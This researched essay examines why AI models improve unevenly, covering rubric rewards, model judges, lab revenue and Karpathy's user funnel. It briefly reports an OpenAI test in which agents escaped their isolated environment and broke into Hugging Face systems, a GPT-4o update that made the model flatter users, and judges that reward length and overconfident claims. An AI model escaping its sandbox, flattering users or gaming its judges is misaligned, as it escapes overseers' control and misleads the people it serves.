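Each criterion has a label that sets its weight: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are worded positively, so an answer earns the weight by avoiding the mistake.

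Suppose someone writes, "A friend borrowed £300 from me in March and hasn't mentioned it since. How do I ask for it back?" A rubric and the marks for two possible answers might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests wording that mentions the £300 and asks when the friend can pay | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Allows for the friend being short of money, for example by suggesting instalments | 0.7 | No | Yes |
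| Suggests raising it in private | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Avoids recommending threats or public shaming | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| **Reward** | | 2.2 / 2.9 = **0.76** | 1.6 / 2.9 = **0.55** |

The training software can use these rewards just as it uses unit test results. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric has one criterion and a program checks it.

The example also shows how much a rubric leaves out. "Ask her in private when she can return the £300" scores 0.76, the same as a thoughtful page-long answer that meets the same three criteria. A blank answer scores 0.31 because it doesn't recommend threats. No criterion covers tone, which may determine whether the two people stay friends.

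Gunjal and colleagues tried the method on medical and scientific questions. Language models wrote a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with the help of a reference answer. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on health conversations and tested it on 1,000 others with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge had rated its training answers from 1 to 10, and 35.9% when the judge had used a rubric. Training with rubrics from human experts produced a similar score, 34.8%.

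Much of that gain came from the reference answers. A model trained with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%, and one trained with rubrics that the language model wrote without a reference scored 32.0%. Everyday advice rarely comes with a reference answer, so 32.0% is the more relevant figure. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, also did worse than a rubric for each question, so a person or a model has to work out what each question needs.

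In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the health answers, so part of the improvement could be skill at writing answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. But training on science rubrics also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, by up to 7% relative to training with a judge's rating alone, and a judge's preferences can't affect those results much.

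Later work uses rubrics to supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method, describes a study in which combining exact checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. Even in mathematics, a rubric can penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Su, Yu and colleagues, in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, found that fixed rules cover few tasks even in subjects with definite answers, and replaced the rules with a model that gives partial credit.

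### How model judges go wrong

All these methods assume that judging an answer is easier than writing one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls this difference the "generation-verification gap". The gap is often large for proofs and programs, but it may be small for advice, because a judge that doesn't know whether the friend has lost her job can't assess the answer any better than the model that wrote it.

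Judges also reward the wrong things. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting, and on the biases of the people who supplied the preferences. According to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study of training models on expert writing, long-windedness is a standard result of training against an imperfect reward. A judge that can't check a claim about tenancy law may also prefer a firm answer to one that expresses doubt. If so, training will make firm statements more common whether or not they are true.

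*Aligning Autoresearch* also argues that a reward is only as good as the judgment of the people it is based on. Ordinary readers' preferences can't establish that a piece of writing meets an expert's standard, and models trained without a good reward tend to produce fluent but poor text, which many people now call "AI slop".

Karpathy conceded that even writing could be made checkable, using a council of model judges. A council helps when its members make different mistakes. If each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 10% of the time. But if all three give longer answers higher scores, the council will too. Judges trained on similar text and similar human preferences probably share many such biases. Karpathy was still optimistic that models could improve at taste, saying he saw nothing fundamental preventing it and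 the labs just hadn't done the work yet.

Another option is to use human writing as the standard. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines automatic checks with adversarial training, which rewards a model for producing text that is hard to tell apart from human writing. This method matched RLVR on accuracy and did substantially better on qualities that RLVR ignores or harms. It doesn't require a list of what makes a story good, but matching human writing is a limited aim if the examples are mediocre.

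### OpenAI's "universal verifier"

In 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* relayed a report by The Information, apparently Palazzolo and Woo's *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*. According to this account, OpenAI increasingly relied on a "universal verifier" that automatically rated answers, even in subjective work such as creative writing. OpenAI reportedly also used it in the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad answers are written proofs, so marking them requires following an argument, not just comparing two numbers. A system that could do this well might plausibly mark other kinds of argument too.

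OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek later promised a much better version of the Olympiad model but said it would fix only some of the limitations of current models (The Decoder, *OpenAI promises a "much better version" of its Olympic math gold model*). In its April 2026 article on Karpathy's post, The Decoder wrote that "nothing concrete has shipped" and that Tworek had left the company.

That verdict is fair if it refers to a product or a published method. But a verifier is a training tool, and OpenAI could use one for years without releasing anything under that name. Dubois says the company has moved reinforcement learning beyond tasks with a known answer and now optimises for how useful a model is in real work. He calls model judges "absolutely critical" and says a large part of his team works on them, but he does not describe one verifier that works for everything.

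OpenAI also published a relevant experiment in June 2026. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on realistic situations and rewarded beneficial traits. Its behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. These benchmarks mostly measure conduct, such as honesty, which does not guarantee good writing. Still, the result shows that training without an answer key can carry over to new areas. This matters for advice, because good advice includes being honest about uncertainty.

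### How fast everyday skills are improving

The best FrontierMath score more than doubled in about nine months, so progress in mathematics is easy to see. Writing and advice have no equally clear measure. Dubois points out that there is no single best way to build a website, so a test can't simply list the errors. Dubois adds that as a model becomes better than most people in a field, fewer people can judge its work.

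The available evidence shows progress. Palazzolo's *GPT-5 Ushers In AI's 'Trough of Disillusionment'* reports that when GPT-5 came out in 2025, developers said it had improved at creative writing as well as coding. The drop in factual errors that OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Luna is a large gain in an everyday setting. But factual accuracy is the easiest part of advice to check, and the drop doesn't show whether the recommendations got wiser.

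Comparisons between models don't give a usable rate of progress either. The small model that Yin and colleagues trained on conversation beat a 2023 version of GPT-4 in 79.4% of Arena-Hard comparisons, after about three hours of training on one eight-processor machine. That could mean conversation is improving extremely fast, but it could equally mean that the judge's preferences are easy to satisfy. Win rates also can't go above 100%, so they flatten out however good the models become.

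Search belongs in a separate category from writing and advice, although Karpathy listed the three together. The question of what year a bridge opened has one right answer, so a developer can use verifiable rewards to train a model to find it. Karpathy's account would therefore predict faster progress on finding facts than on recommending a plumber, even though both involve search.

Progress may also look slow simply because models already do many everyday tasks well. OpenAI has said that many users no longer notice when models get better because typical language tasks have become trivial, according to The Decoder. If a model could already write a good thank-you letter in 2025, the next model can do little to improve on it, however its developer trained it. This may explain much of the difference that ordinary users feel, though it can't explain poor answers to hard personal questions. Karpathy's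 claim that everyday uses have improved less dramatically is plausible, but nobody has measured the two rates of improvement on a common scale.

### General ability or separate training

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds, either of which would produce the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world. After removing the factor common to all the scores, it found a smaller pattern in which some models were relatively strong at agentic tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that fitted this pattern best were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, but this had not made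 its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a stronger case that models need separate training for each skill in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Companies build practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use, so Patel takes this preparation as a sign that models generalise poorly. He gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that this would be easy to train for. Patel answers that jobs are full of such small tasks, which vary between laboratories, and that people are valuable because nobody needs to build a training programme for each one.

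However, Patel's evidence is ambiguous, because a company might pay for Excel practice even if models generalised well. Teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model work it out on the job. Patel accepts this for common tools but not for knowledge specific to each workplace. A reader of his essay replied that enough varied practice might teach agents to work out unfamiliar jobs as they go, much as pretraining gave models common sense. Kimi K2.7 Code's improvement in unfamiliar harnesses is a small step towards this, but the model was still doing agentic work.

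Dubois's position lies between the two. He sees nothing "deeply special" about code or mathematics that would stop other fields from reaching the same level, but he expects each field to need its own data and people who understand it. On that view, the gap can close, but not through better coding alone.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two possibilities by benchmarking models on an unusual skill they have never practised, to see whether their scores follow general capability. But developers don't publish what their models have trained on, so outsiders can't tell which skills the models haven't practised.

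## How commercial priorities decide what gets trained

AI companies don't publish what their models practise, but they have disclosed a good deal about who pays them. Karpathy thinks the paying customers largely determine the practice. This is the commercial cause from his post of 9 April. On 30 April, Karpathy put it more bluntly, writing that revenue and "TAM" dictate what the leading companies put into reinforcement learning. (TAM, or total addressable market, is what a product could earn if every possible customer bought it.)

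For commercial priorities to explain jaggedness, technical customers have to bring in more money, and companies have to respond by directing staff and practice tasks towards technical work. Those tasks have to make up a large part of the training, and the training has to raise technical ability more than everyday ability. Outsiders can see revenue fairly well, but they get only glimpses of the staffing and practice tasks, and they can see almost nothing of the final training mix.

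### "Verifiable" plus "labs care"

At Sequoia on 20 April, Karpathy summed up jaggedness as "verifiable" plus "labs care". He said the labs, the companies that develop frontier models, create more reinforcement learning environments for work that is worth more, such as code. An environment is a practice setting with a task, the tools to attempt it and a way to score the result. One might be a copy of an online shop with a broken checkout, plus a test of whether a purchase goes through.

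Karpathy's example of a lab caring about a skill was the chess data in GPT-4's pretraining. He thinks the model played better mainly because somebody at OpenAI decided to add that data, though some people took the improvement as a sign that models were getting smarter in general. He said users are "slightly at the mercy" of such decisions and have to find out by trial what a model can do, because it comes without a manual. He worked at OpenAI in the year GPT-4 came out, so he may well be right about the data, but he gave no source beyond saying he thought it was public information.

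A formula for all this has circulated under Karpathy's name, although he did not say it on stage. It comes from a summary that an AI model wrote from the talk, his blog posts and his tweets. Karpathy read the summary, found no "glaring mistakes" and posted it above the transcript. The formula, which the summary calls rough, is:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

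Taken literally, the formula fails on the summary's own example of a spike, chess. Hardly any company would pay for a chess-playing chatbot, and a product is close to zero if any of its factors is, so the formula predicts almost no spike in chess. It also counts money twice, because training attention is supposed to depend on economic value already. The formula works better as a checklist of things that can raise an ability than as a calculation.

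Karpathy also told the founders in the audience that the leading labs don't currently train on some valuable environments, though he wouldn't name any. If he's right, commercial value alone doesn't guarantee training, because somebody still has to notice the opportunity and build the tasks.

### Who pays for AI

Companies account for 80% of Anthropic's business, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*. Anthropic has concentrated on coding and stayed out of image generators, AI browsers and shopping tools. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, fourteen times that of a year earlier. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that 11,900 customers now pay it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

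Coders seem to account for much of business revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* that Claude Enterprise users who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average. Willison (2026), who describes himself as only a moderately heavy user, calculates in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that his own month of coding with Claude Code would have cost about $1,200 at the prices businesses pay, about sixteen times that figure.

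OpenAI started with consumers and has moved towards businesses. Business customers supplied roughly 20% of its revenue in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2026. In August, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that businesses now brought in more revenue than consumers, months earlier than the company had forecast. TNW's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT* attributes this to a person at the meeting, who also put total revenue at $40 billion a year at the current rate.

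The most direct estimate of spending on coding comes from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Menlo put companies' 2026 spending on AI applications at $77.3 billion, including $34.0 billion (44%) for coding and $25.0 billion for general chatbots. Claude Code and Codex together account for $24.0 billion, up from about $1 billion the year before. The exact numbers deserve some caution because Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and based them partly on a survey of nearly 400 American managers, but an error large enough to make coding a minor category seems unlikely.

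The timing doesn't fit Karpathy's explanation well, though, because the companies were training models on code before most of the revenue arrived. Epoch AI traces the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that practised on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Spending on the two coding agents was still around $1 billion in 2025. Willison says coding agents became really useful in November 2025, and dates the effect on the companies' revenue to April 2026. The companies may have foreseen the money, but it's at least as likely that they began with code because it was easy to score, and that the revenue then gave them a reason to continue.

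AI companies now have a strong financial reason to train models for what their customers want. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, notes that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Customers move to the newest model quickly, so an improvement that matters to them pays off within months. Programmers may be unusual customers, Lorica adds, because companies tend to want more software when it gets cheaper to write, whereas an insurer that processes claims faster still has the same number of claims.

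### What people ask ChatGPT

The money comes from a very different mix of tasks than people bring to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from consumer accounts, written between May 2024 and mid-2025. Only 4.2% were about computer programming. Nearly 80% of conversations involved practical guidance, looking for information or writing, which are roughly the uses Karpathy said had improved least. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work, up from 53% a year earlier.

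The study understates how much people use OpenAI's models for code, because it leaves out business accounts and software that connects to the models directly. Requests for technical help fell from about 12% of messages to 5% in a year, possibly because programmers were moving to specialised tools. According to OpenAI's June figures, its enterprise customers already get more text from Codex than from ChatGPT. So programming may be a large share of the models' output even if it is a tiny share of requests in the chat window.

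Claude has a smaller and more technical user base. EMARKETER expects 5.4% of American internet users to use it weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT and 21.8% for Google's Gemini. Chatterji and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that programming made up a third of work-related conversations with Claude. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people handed over a complete task had risen from 27% to 39%. Within coding, people were creating more new programs and doing less debugging. Anthropic suggests that users could now get more done in a single exchange. If so, people took on more ambitious coding work with Claude because it had become better at coding, which brings in more revenue and gives Anthropic another reason to train on code.

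### From revenue to practice tasks

No public staff list confirms Karpathy's claim that technical abilities get the largest share of a company's staff. Willison counted job advertisements in May 2026 and found that 229 of OpenAI's 703 openings and 105 of Anthropic's 390 were for enterprise sales and support. These openings show that both companies want to sell to businesses, but sales and support staff don't decide what a model is trained to do.

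Decisions about computing power are more informative, since training uses so much of it. In the spring, OpenAI was giving its video generator, Sora, a lower priority to free computing power for a new model intended for professional work, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI's "Spud" Targets Enterprise as CFO Friar Reports 40% Revenue Shift*. A consumer product lost resources to a business one, as Karpathy's account would predict. However, the report is second-hand and concerns video rather than advice or writing.

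Companies also buy environments from outside suppliers, and these purchases give some idea of what they want models to learn. Epoch AI cites a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a single year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, says Anthropic appears to be the largest buyer of environments for coding and computer use, but estimates its spending with suppliers in those areas at tens of millions of dollars a year. The first figure is at least ten times the second, partly because it was a plan for every kind of environment, while the second covers only certain suppliers. Neither is reliable enough to support strong conclusions.

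The contents of the environments are clearer than their cost. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, for which Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at suppliers and AI companies, reports that mathematics and coding tasks came first and that office work is now a major area of growth. This work includes filing reports, editing spreadsheets and finding records in Salesforce, a program sales teams use to track customers. SemiAnalysis describes suppliers building copies of Slack, Gmail and other workplace software and combining them into longer tasks. For example, a simulated colleague might message a model halfway through a programming job to ask for an extra feature. Employers would pay for all of this work. A supplier could just as easily build an environment for planning a week of cheap dinners, but it would have to find a buyer for it.

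AI companies have reasons besides customer demand to want a model that codes well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. An AI company employs many programmers, so coding ability would be valuable to it even if nobody else paid for it. This is consistent with "labs care", but it weakens the claim that customer revenue determines what gets trained.

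### A training choice that moved an ability

Outsiders can rarely see how a change in a company's training data affects a model's test scores. They could in October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to make the model less useful to criminals. As a result, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026).

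This supports Karpathy's view that what a company puts into the training mix affects what the model can do, but it also shows that much of an ability can remain when the material is removed. The previous model had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.5 points with the cyberattack material and still gained 48 without it. About five-sixths of the improvement must have come from something else. General programming skill is the obvious candidate, because a model that can read code closely enough to repair it can probably also see how to break it. Leaving a subject out of training therefore does limited damage when a closely related subject stays in, but a coding environment contains nothing so closely related to advice about a family quarrel.

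Moonshot's motive was safety, and OpenAI can't have included the chess data to increase sales. Both cases show that training choices change abilities, but not that money drives those choices.

### Separating money from checkability

Code is both easy to check and lucrative, so we can't tell from models' rapid progress at coding which property matters more. The table sorts tasks by each property separately.

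| | Lucrative | Not very lucrative |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to check** | Fixing a bug in a bank's payment software | Solving a chess problem |
| **Hard to check** | Advising a company on whether to buy a rival | Writing a best man's speech |

Karpathy's technical and commercial causes would lead to the same result for the bug and the speech, so those examples don't help distinguish between the causes. The chess problem and the takeover advice are more useful.

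Models don't excel at every task whose answers are easy to check. The car wash question and counting the coffee mugs in a photograph are about as easy to score as the chess problem, but models have been slow to master both. They improved at chess once somebody added the data. This is the best evidence for the "labs care" part of Karpathy's explanation, since the tasks differ mainly in whether anyone worked on them.

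Research mathematics also belongs in that cell, and it doesn't fit a purely financial explanation. Few businesses buy proofs, yet mathematics is one of the models' strongest subjects and was among the first that companies used for reinforcement learning. Companies had other reasons to care about it, such as prestige and the hope that practice at mathematics would improve reasoning in general. The phrase "labs care" covers all of these reasons, so it is more accurate than "revenue dictates", but it is also harder to prove wrong because almost any strength can be attributed to somebody at a lab having cared.

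Banks would pay a great deal for good takeover advice, but it is as hard to score as personal advice. AI companies are trying to train models for this kind of work despite the difficulty. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, the training-data supplier Mercor describes recruiting lawyers, doctors and bankers to build tests and environments for the leading labs. Mercor has an obvious interest in presenting this as the future. Still, nobody seems to be hiring people on that scale to build tests for wedding speeches, although a speech is no harder to grade than a legal opinion and could be scored with the same sort of rubric.

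Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work released in January 2026, may show whether the investment is working. Anthropic says in its filing that people took up Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage, but adoption doesn't measure quality. A better test would be to compare how much AI models' legal, financial and personal advice improves over a few years. All three are hard to check, so if legal and financial advice improves much faster, money would be the most likely explanation.

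### A billion consumers and their advertisers

One could object that everyday users are also an important market. A billion people use ChatGPT each week. Even after OpenAI began earning more from businesses than from consumers, consumers were presumably still bringing in nearly $20 billion a year. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and six months later they were close to bringing in $1 billion a year. On this view, OpenAI should worry a great deal about a chatbot that gives silly answers about car washes.

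Just under $20 billion from a billion weekly users comes to less than $20 each per year. Willison points out that in February only 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users were paying subscribers, while companies may spend $200 or more a month on each employee who uses an agent. Advertising makes up about 2.5% of OpenAI's revenue so far. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic sells no advertising. The company earns its money from subscriptions and metered usage.

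Both companies now charge enterprise customers for the tokens their agents use, so a model that can work usefully for three hours earns more than one that gets stuck after ten minutes. But if a free user's question sets off three minutes of reasoning, OpenAI pays for the computing and earns nothing unless the user later subscribes or looks at an advertisement. A company may therefore prefer to answer free users cheaply, even if it values them highly.

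Companies do train models for consumers, but partly for qualities other than accuracy, such as speed and tone. OpenAI designed ChatGPT's voice mode and the default for free users to respond quickly. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users. It later explained, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed. The incentive to please consumers was strong enough to change the model's behaviour noticeably within one update, but it did not improve the answers.

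The drop in factual errors with the free model GPT-5.6 Luna showed that OpenAI hasn't neglected accuracy entirely. OpenAI may have worked on accuracy for its free users, or those users may have benefited from training meant for businesses, which also need correct answers about tax and contracts. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the training mix.

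## How experience shapes what people believe about AI

Ordinary users see even less of how companies train their models than outside analysts do. They judge AI by the answers they have seen, so two sensible people can disagree because they have seen different answers. Both groups in Karpathy's April post, the people who laugh at AI and the enthusiasts, are generalising from biased samples of the same technology.

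### Three biased samples

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a chatbot one question, and 200 of them get a wrong answer. If those 200 give up and the rest carry on, only the other 800 will notice when a better model arrives. Someone who gave up in 2025 can still be judging chatbots by that one answer in late 2026. An undeserved bad opinion therefore tends to last longer than an undeserved good one, because people who like a product keep testing it.

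People may also overestimate the model they tried. Willison suspects that many users of ChatGPT's voice mode didn't know how weak its model was, since people naturally assume that an AI they can talk to is the smartest one available. Users who don't know this have no reason to discount its answers when they judge what AI can do.

Clips are an even worse sample, because hardly anyone shares a video of a chatbot getting an easy question right. If a million people ask a question and 1% get a silly answer, there are 10,000 failures, and a single funny recording of one can reach millions of viewers. A clip's view count therefore doesn't measure the failure rate. The car wash failure was in fact common, as 42 of 53 models got the question wrong in Opper's first test, but nobody could have learned that from the clip. People also keep citing the mistakes in clips after the products have been replaced.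 An October 2026 article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂，全世界只有5000人知道它有多恐怖*, still used voice mode's car wash mistake to describe what casual users see, three months after OpenAI had replaced the voice system.

A programmer who works with Codex all day has a much larger sample, but it comes from the strongest products in the field where models are strongest. The agent runs the tests and fixes many of its own mistakes before the programmer sees them. Experienced users also learn which jobs to hand over. If they give an agent only the work it does well, they will see it succeed nearly every time and may come to expect the same in fields where nothing catches the errors. Programmers share their best results, too. Fortune reported that in October 2025 Karpathy blamed demos, benchmark contests and similar displays for inflating people's sense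 of what AI could do.

### Karpathy's four groups

On X in October 2026, Karpathy replaced his two groups with a funnel of four. The table gives his estimates as two news sites reported them on 12 October, the Ukrainian InternetUA in *Лише п’ять тисяч людей у світі знають справжню силу ШІ* (2026) and the Chinese 凤凰网 (Ifeng) in *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026).

| Group | Number of people | Share of humanity | What they do with AI |
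|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no contact | 6 billion | 75% | Little or nothing |
| Occasional users of free products | 1–2 billion | 20% | Look things up, polish emails, ask for small favours |
| Professional users in code, mathematics and similar fields | 20 million | 0.2% | Hand whole projects to agents |
| People with access to unreleased systems | 5,000 | 0.00006% | Run thousands of agents together for weeks |

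Karpathy no longer describes people who are unimpressed by AI as laughing at its old mistakes. He counts many professionals among the occasional users, including executives who spend most of their time dealing with other people. They can follow the argument about AI but know of its abilities only secondhand, and he accepts that the tools may not help them much. According to 凤凰网, some of his non-technical friends have told him that the tools don't do much for them.

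The professional users have watched agents build apps, copy them, translate them into other programming languages and decompile them (recover readable code from a finished program). Karpathy added that less than a year earlier he was still typing code by hand, occasionally pressing Tab to let the editor complete a line.

The 5,000 insiders see large groups of agents look for unknown security flaws, attack and defend computer systems at machine speed, and work on scientific and mathematical problems. The public has seen some of this too. 凤凰网 describes an OpenAI security test in July 2026 in which agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 research questions. Karpathy mentioned both as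 examples of people falling behind in checking and understanding what AI has done. Even insiders with access to the strongest systems may not have an accurate view of them, because they haven't had time to check all the results.

Much of the press reported little beyond the top of the funnel. InternetUA's headline says that only five thousand people know AI's true power. 华尔街见闻 went further, adding its own wording about terrifying abilities that were completely out of control. A second article on the Chinese portal, 凤凰网's *全球只有5000人能用上最强AI，卡帕西：80亿人正被加速甩开* (2026), has a headline about 8 billion people falling behind ever faster. Most of the funnel's argument concerns the divide between the occasional users and the 20 million professionals, but readers of this coverage could easily conclude that the important divide is between 5,000 insiders and everyone else.

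### Why the size of the task matters

Karpathy gave three reasons for the differences between the groups: the size of the tasks people bring, the jaggedness of the models, and access to free, paid or internal versions. (凤凰网 lists money as the third reason and treats access as part of it.) The April post already included jaggedness and access, but not task size.

Improvements in a model are hard to notice on small tasks. Suppose an older model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and a newer one 99.9%. On a question that takes one step, a user would need hundreds of tries to notice the difference. On a job with 500 steps, the older model's chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and the newer model's is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. Real agents can correct mistakes, so both figures would be higher in practice, but a user with the long job would still see a change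 from hopeless to useful.

Some of what looked in April like slow progress in everyday areas could therefore be fast progress on tasks too small to reveal it.

Task size and subject usually go together, since programmers have large digital projects and most other people don't. But a couple organising a wedding for 300 guests have a big non-technical job, while a programmer who asks how to format a date has a small technical one. The couple should notice more progress than the programmer if task size matters most, and less if verifiable rewards and commercial priorities do. Karpathy's funnel can't show which matters most, because its professional users have large tasks, technical subjects and the best products.

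### Checking the estimates

Karpathy's numbers are rough guesses, but some can be compared with other figures. Microsoft estimated in a September 2026 report on the spread of AI that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网. About 5.3 billion people are in that age range, so that is roughly 1 billion users. Including children and older people would raise the total somewhat. OpenAI's figure of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users also suggests a total above 1 billion, since some people use only other products. Both figures fit the lower half of Karpathy's range for occasional users better than the upper half.

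If Microsoft is right, about 7 billion people didn't use generative AI that quarter, a billion more than Karpathy has in his largest group. But Microsoft counts use within a period, while Karpathy means people who have had almost no contact at all. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2025, disliked it and never went back is a non-user in Microsoft's figures but has had some contact. Karpathy's April argument centers on such people, but the October funnel has no separate category for them.

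AI use varies widely between countries. Microsoft's figure is 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% for Singapore, but 28.8% for the global North as a whole and 16.2% for the global South. InternetUA cites OpenAI research showing that ChatGPT use per person is growing fastest in the global South, particularly in Latin America. Even in richer countries, most people of working age apparently don't use these products, so much of public opinion about AI must come from news, conversation and clips.

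The figure of 20 million professional users is harder to check. Menlo Ventures estimated that companies would spend $24 billion on Claude Code and Codex in 2026, which is $100 a month for each of 20 million people. If companies spend $200 a month per user instead, that covers only 10 million. Some professionals use other tools or pay for their own, so 20 million seems roughly right, though it could easily be off by a factor of two.

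Few consumers pay for AI. In a sample of American consumers' electronic receipts, the investment firm a16z found that 4.5% of those eligible for its analysis subscribed to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, up from 2.1% a year earlier. 凤凰网 reports that the median subscriber spent $25 a month, while the top 1% averaged $903 and accounted for 19.5% of all spending. The lower half accounted for 16.6%, or about $15 a month each. Paying customers therefore don't all have the same experience of frontier AI, and Karpathy was right to count professional use separately from subscriptions.

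No public figure allows a check on the 5,000 insiders. The companies don't disclose how many employees can use their unreleased models.

In December, Geier (2026) redrew the funnel with updated numbers and made each tier's area proportional to the number of people in it. In this version, over two-thirds of humanity have basically no contact with AI, and under half of one percent use it professionally for coding, mathematics or strategy. Both figures are compatible with Karpathy's. Geier had to enlarge the insiders' dot to make it visible. If 5,000 people got one square millimetre, a chart of 8 billion would need 1.6 square metres.

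### Whether use changes people's minds

If experience drives belief, people who use AI more should think more highly of it, and in surveys experts do. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults in general. Some of the adults had never used a chatbot, but even among chatbot users, 61% of experts called chatbots extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the general public.

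These figures can't show that using AI made the experts optimistic. Pew chose its experts from people who had presented work at AI conferences, and people who think AI is useless seldom work in the field. Experts' incomes also depend on the field, and they may be better at getting good answers from AI. Their shared experience didn't lead them to the same opinion, as 63% of the male experts expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of the female experts. Pew did the interviews in 2024, before the coding agents that impressed Karpathy existed, so those agents can't have created the gap between experts and the public.

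The Stay SaaSy line that Karpathy was answering makes a more specific claim about coders' awe of AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found something close to the opposite. Across several studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical and filled them with awe. This suggests that awe can come from ignorance as well as experience, and that it is a poor measure of how much experience someone has with AI. The finding doesn't refute the claim about coders, since knowing how AI works is different from using it to write software.

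Comparing paying users with free users has the same problem as comparing experts with the public. Paying users may be impressed because they get a better product, or they may have subscribed because the free one already impressed them. The doubling of a16z's share of subscribers in a year is consistent with both explanations.

A proper test would give a random selection of free users a year of Codex and ask for their opinions before and after. If Karpathy is right, the programmers among them should change their minds much more than the people who mainly want advice. A cheaper version could use changes that companies already make. When OpenAI gave its free users the Think button in August 2026, those users got a better product without having chosen to pay for it. Surveying the same people before and after that date would have avoided most of the self-selection problem, though the survey would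 still have needed to account for whatever else they read about AI that month.

### Who forecast progress best

Forecasts offer another test because they can be checked against what happened. In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated its progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were furthest off. AI experts also underestimated progress, but by less. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic.

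The ranking fits Karpathy's view that people closer to frontier AI understand it better. Superforecasters are very good at weighing evidence, so their poor results suggest that general forecasting skill doesn't make up for having less contact with the technology. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

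But anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress will look accurate after 18 months of it. Company leaders have a reason to sound confident whatever they know, because they have to attract investors and staff. In a slow period, the same habit would have put them at the bottom of the ranking. They also help to bring about the results they forecast. Some people close to AI underestimated progress too. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, about a third of what models had reached by September.

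### When professional users misjudge their own work

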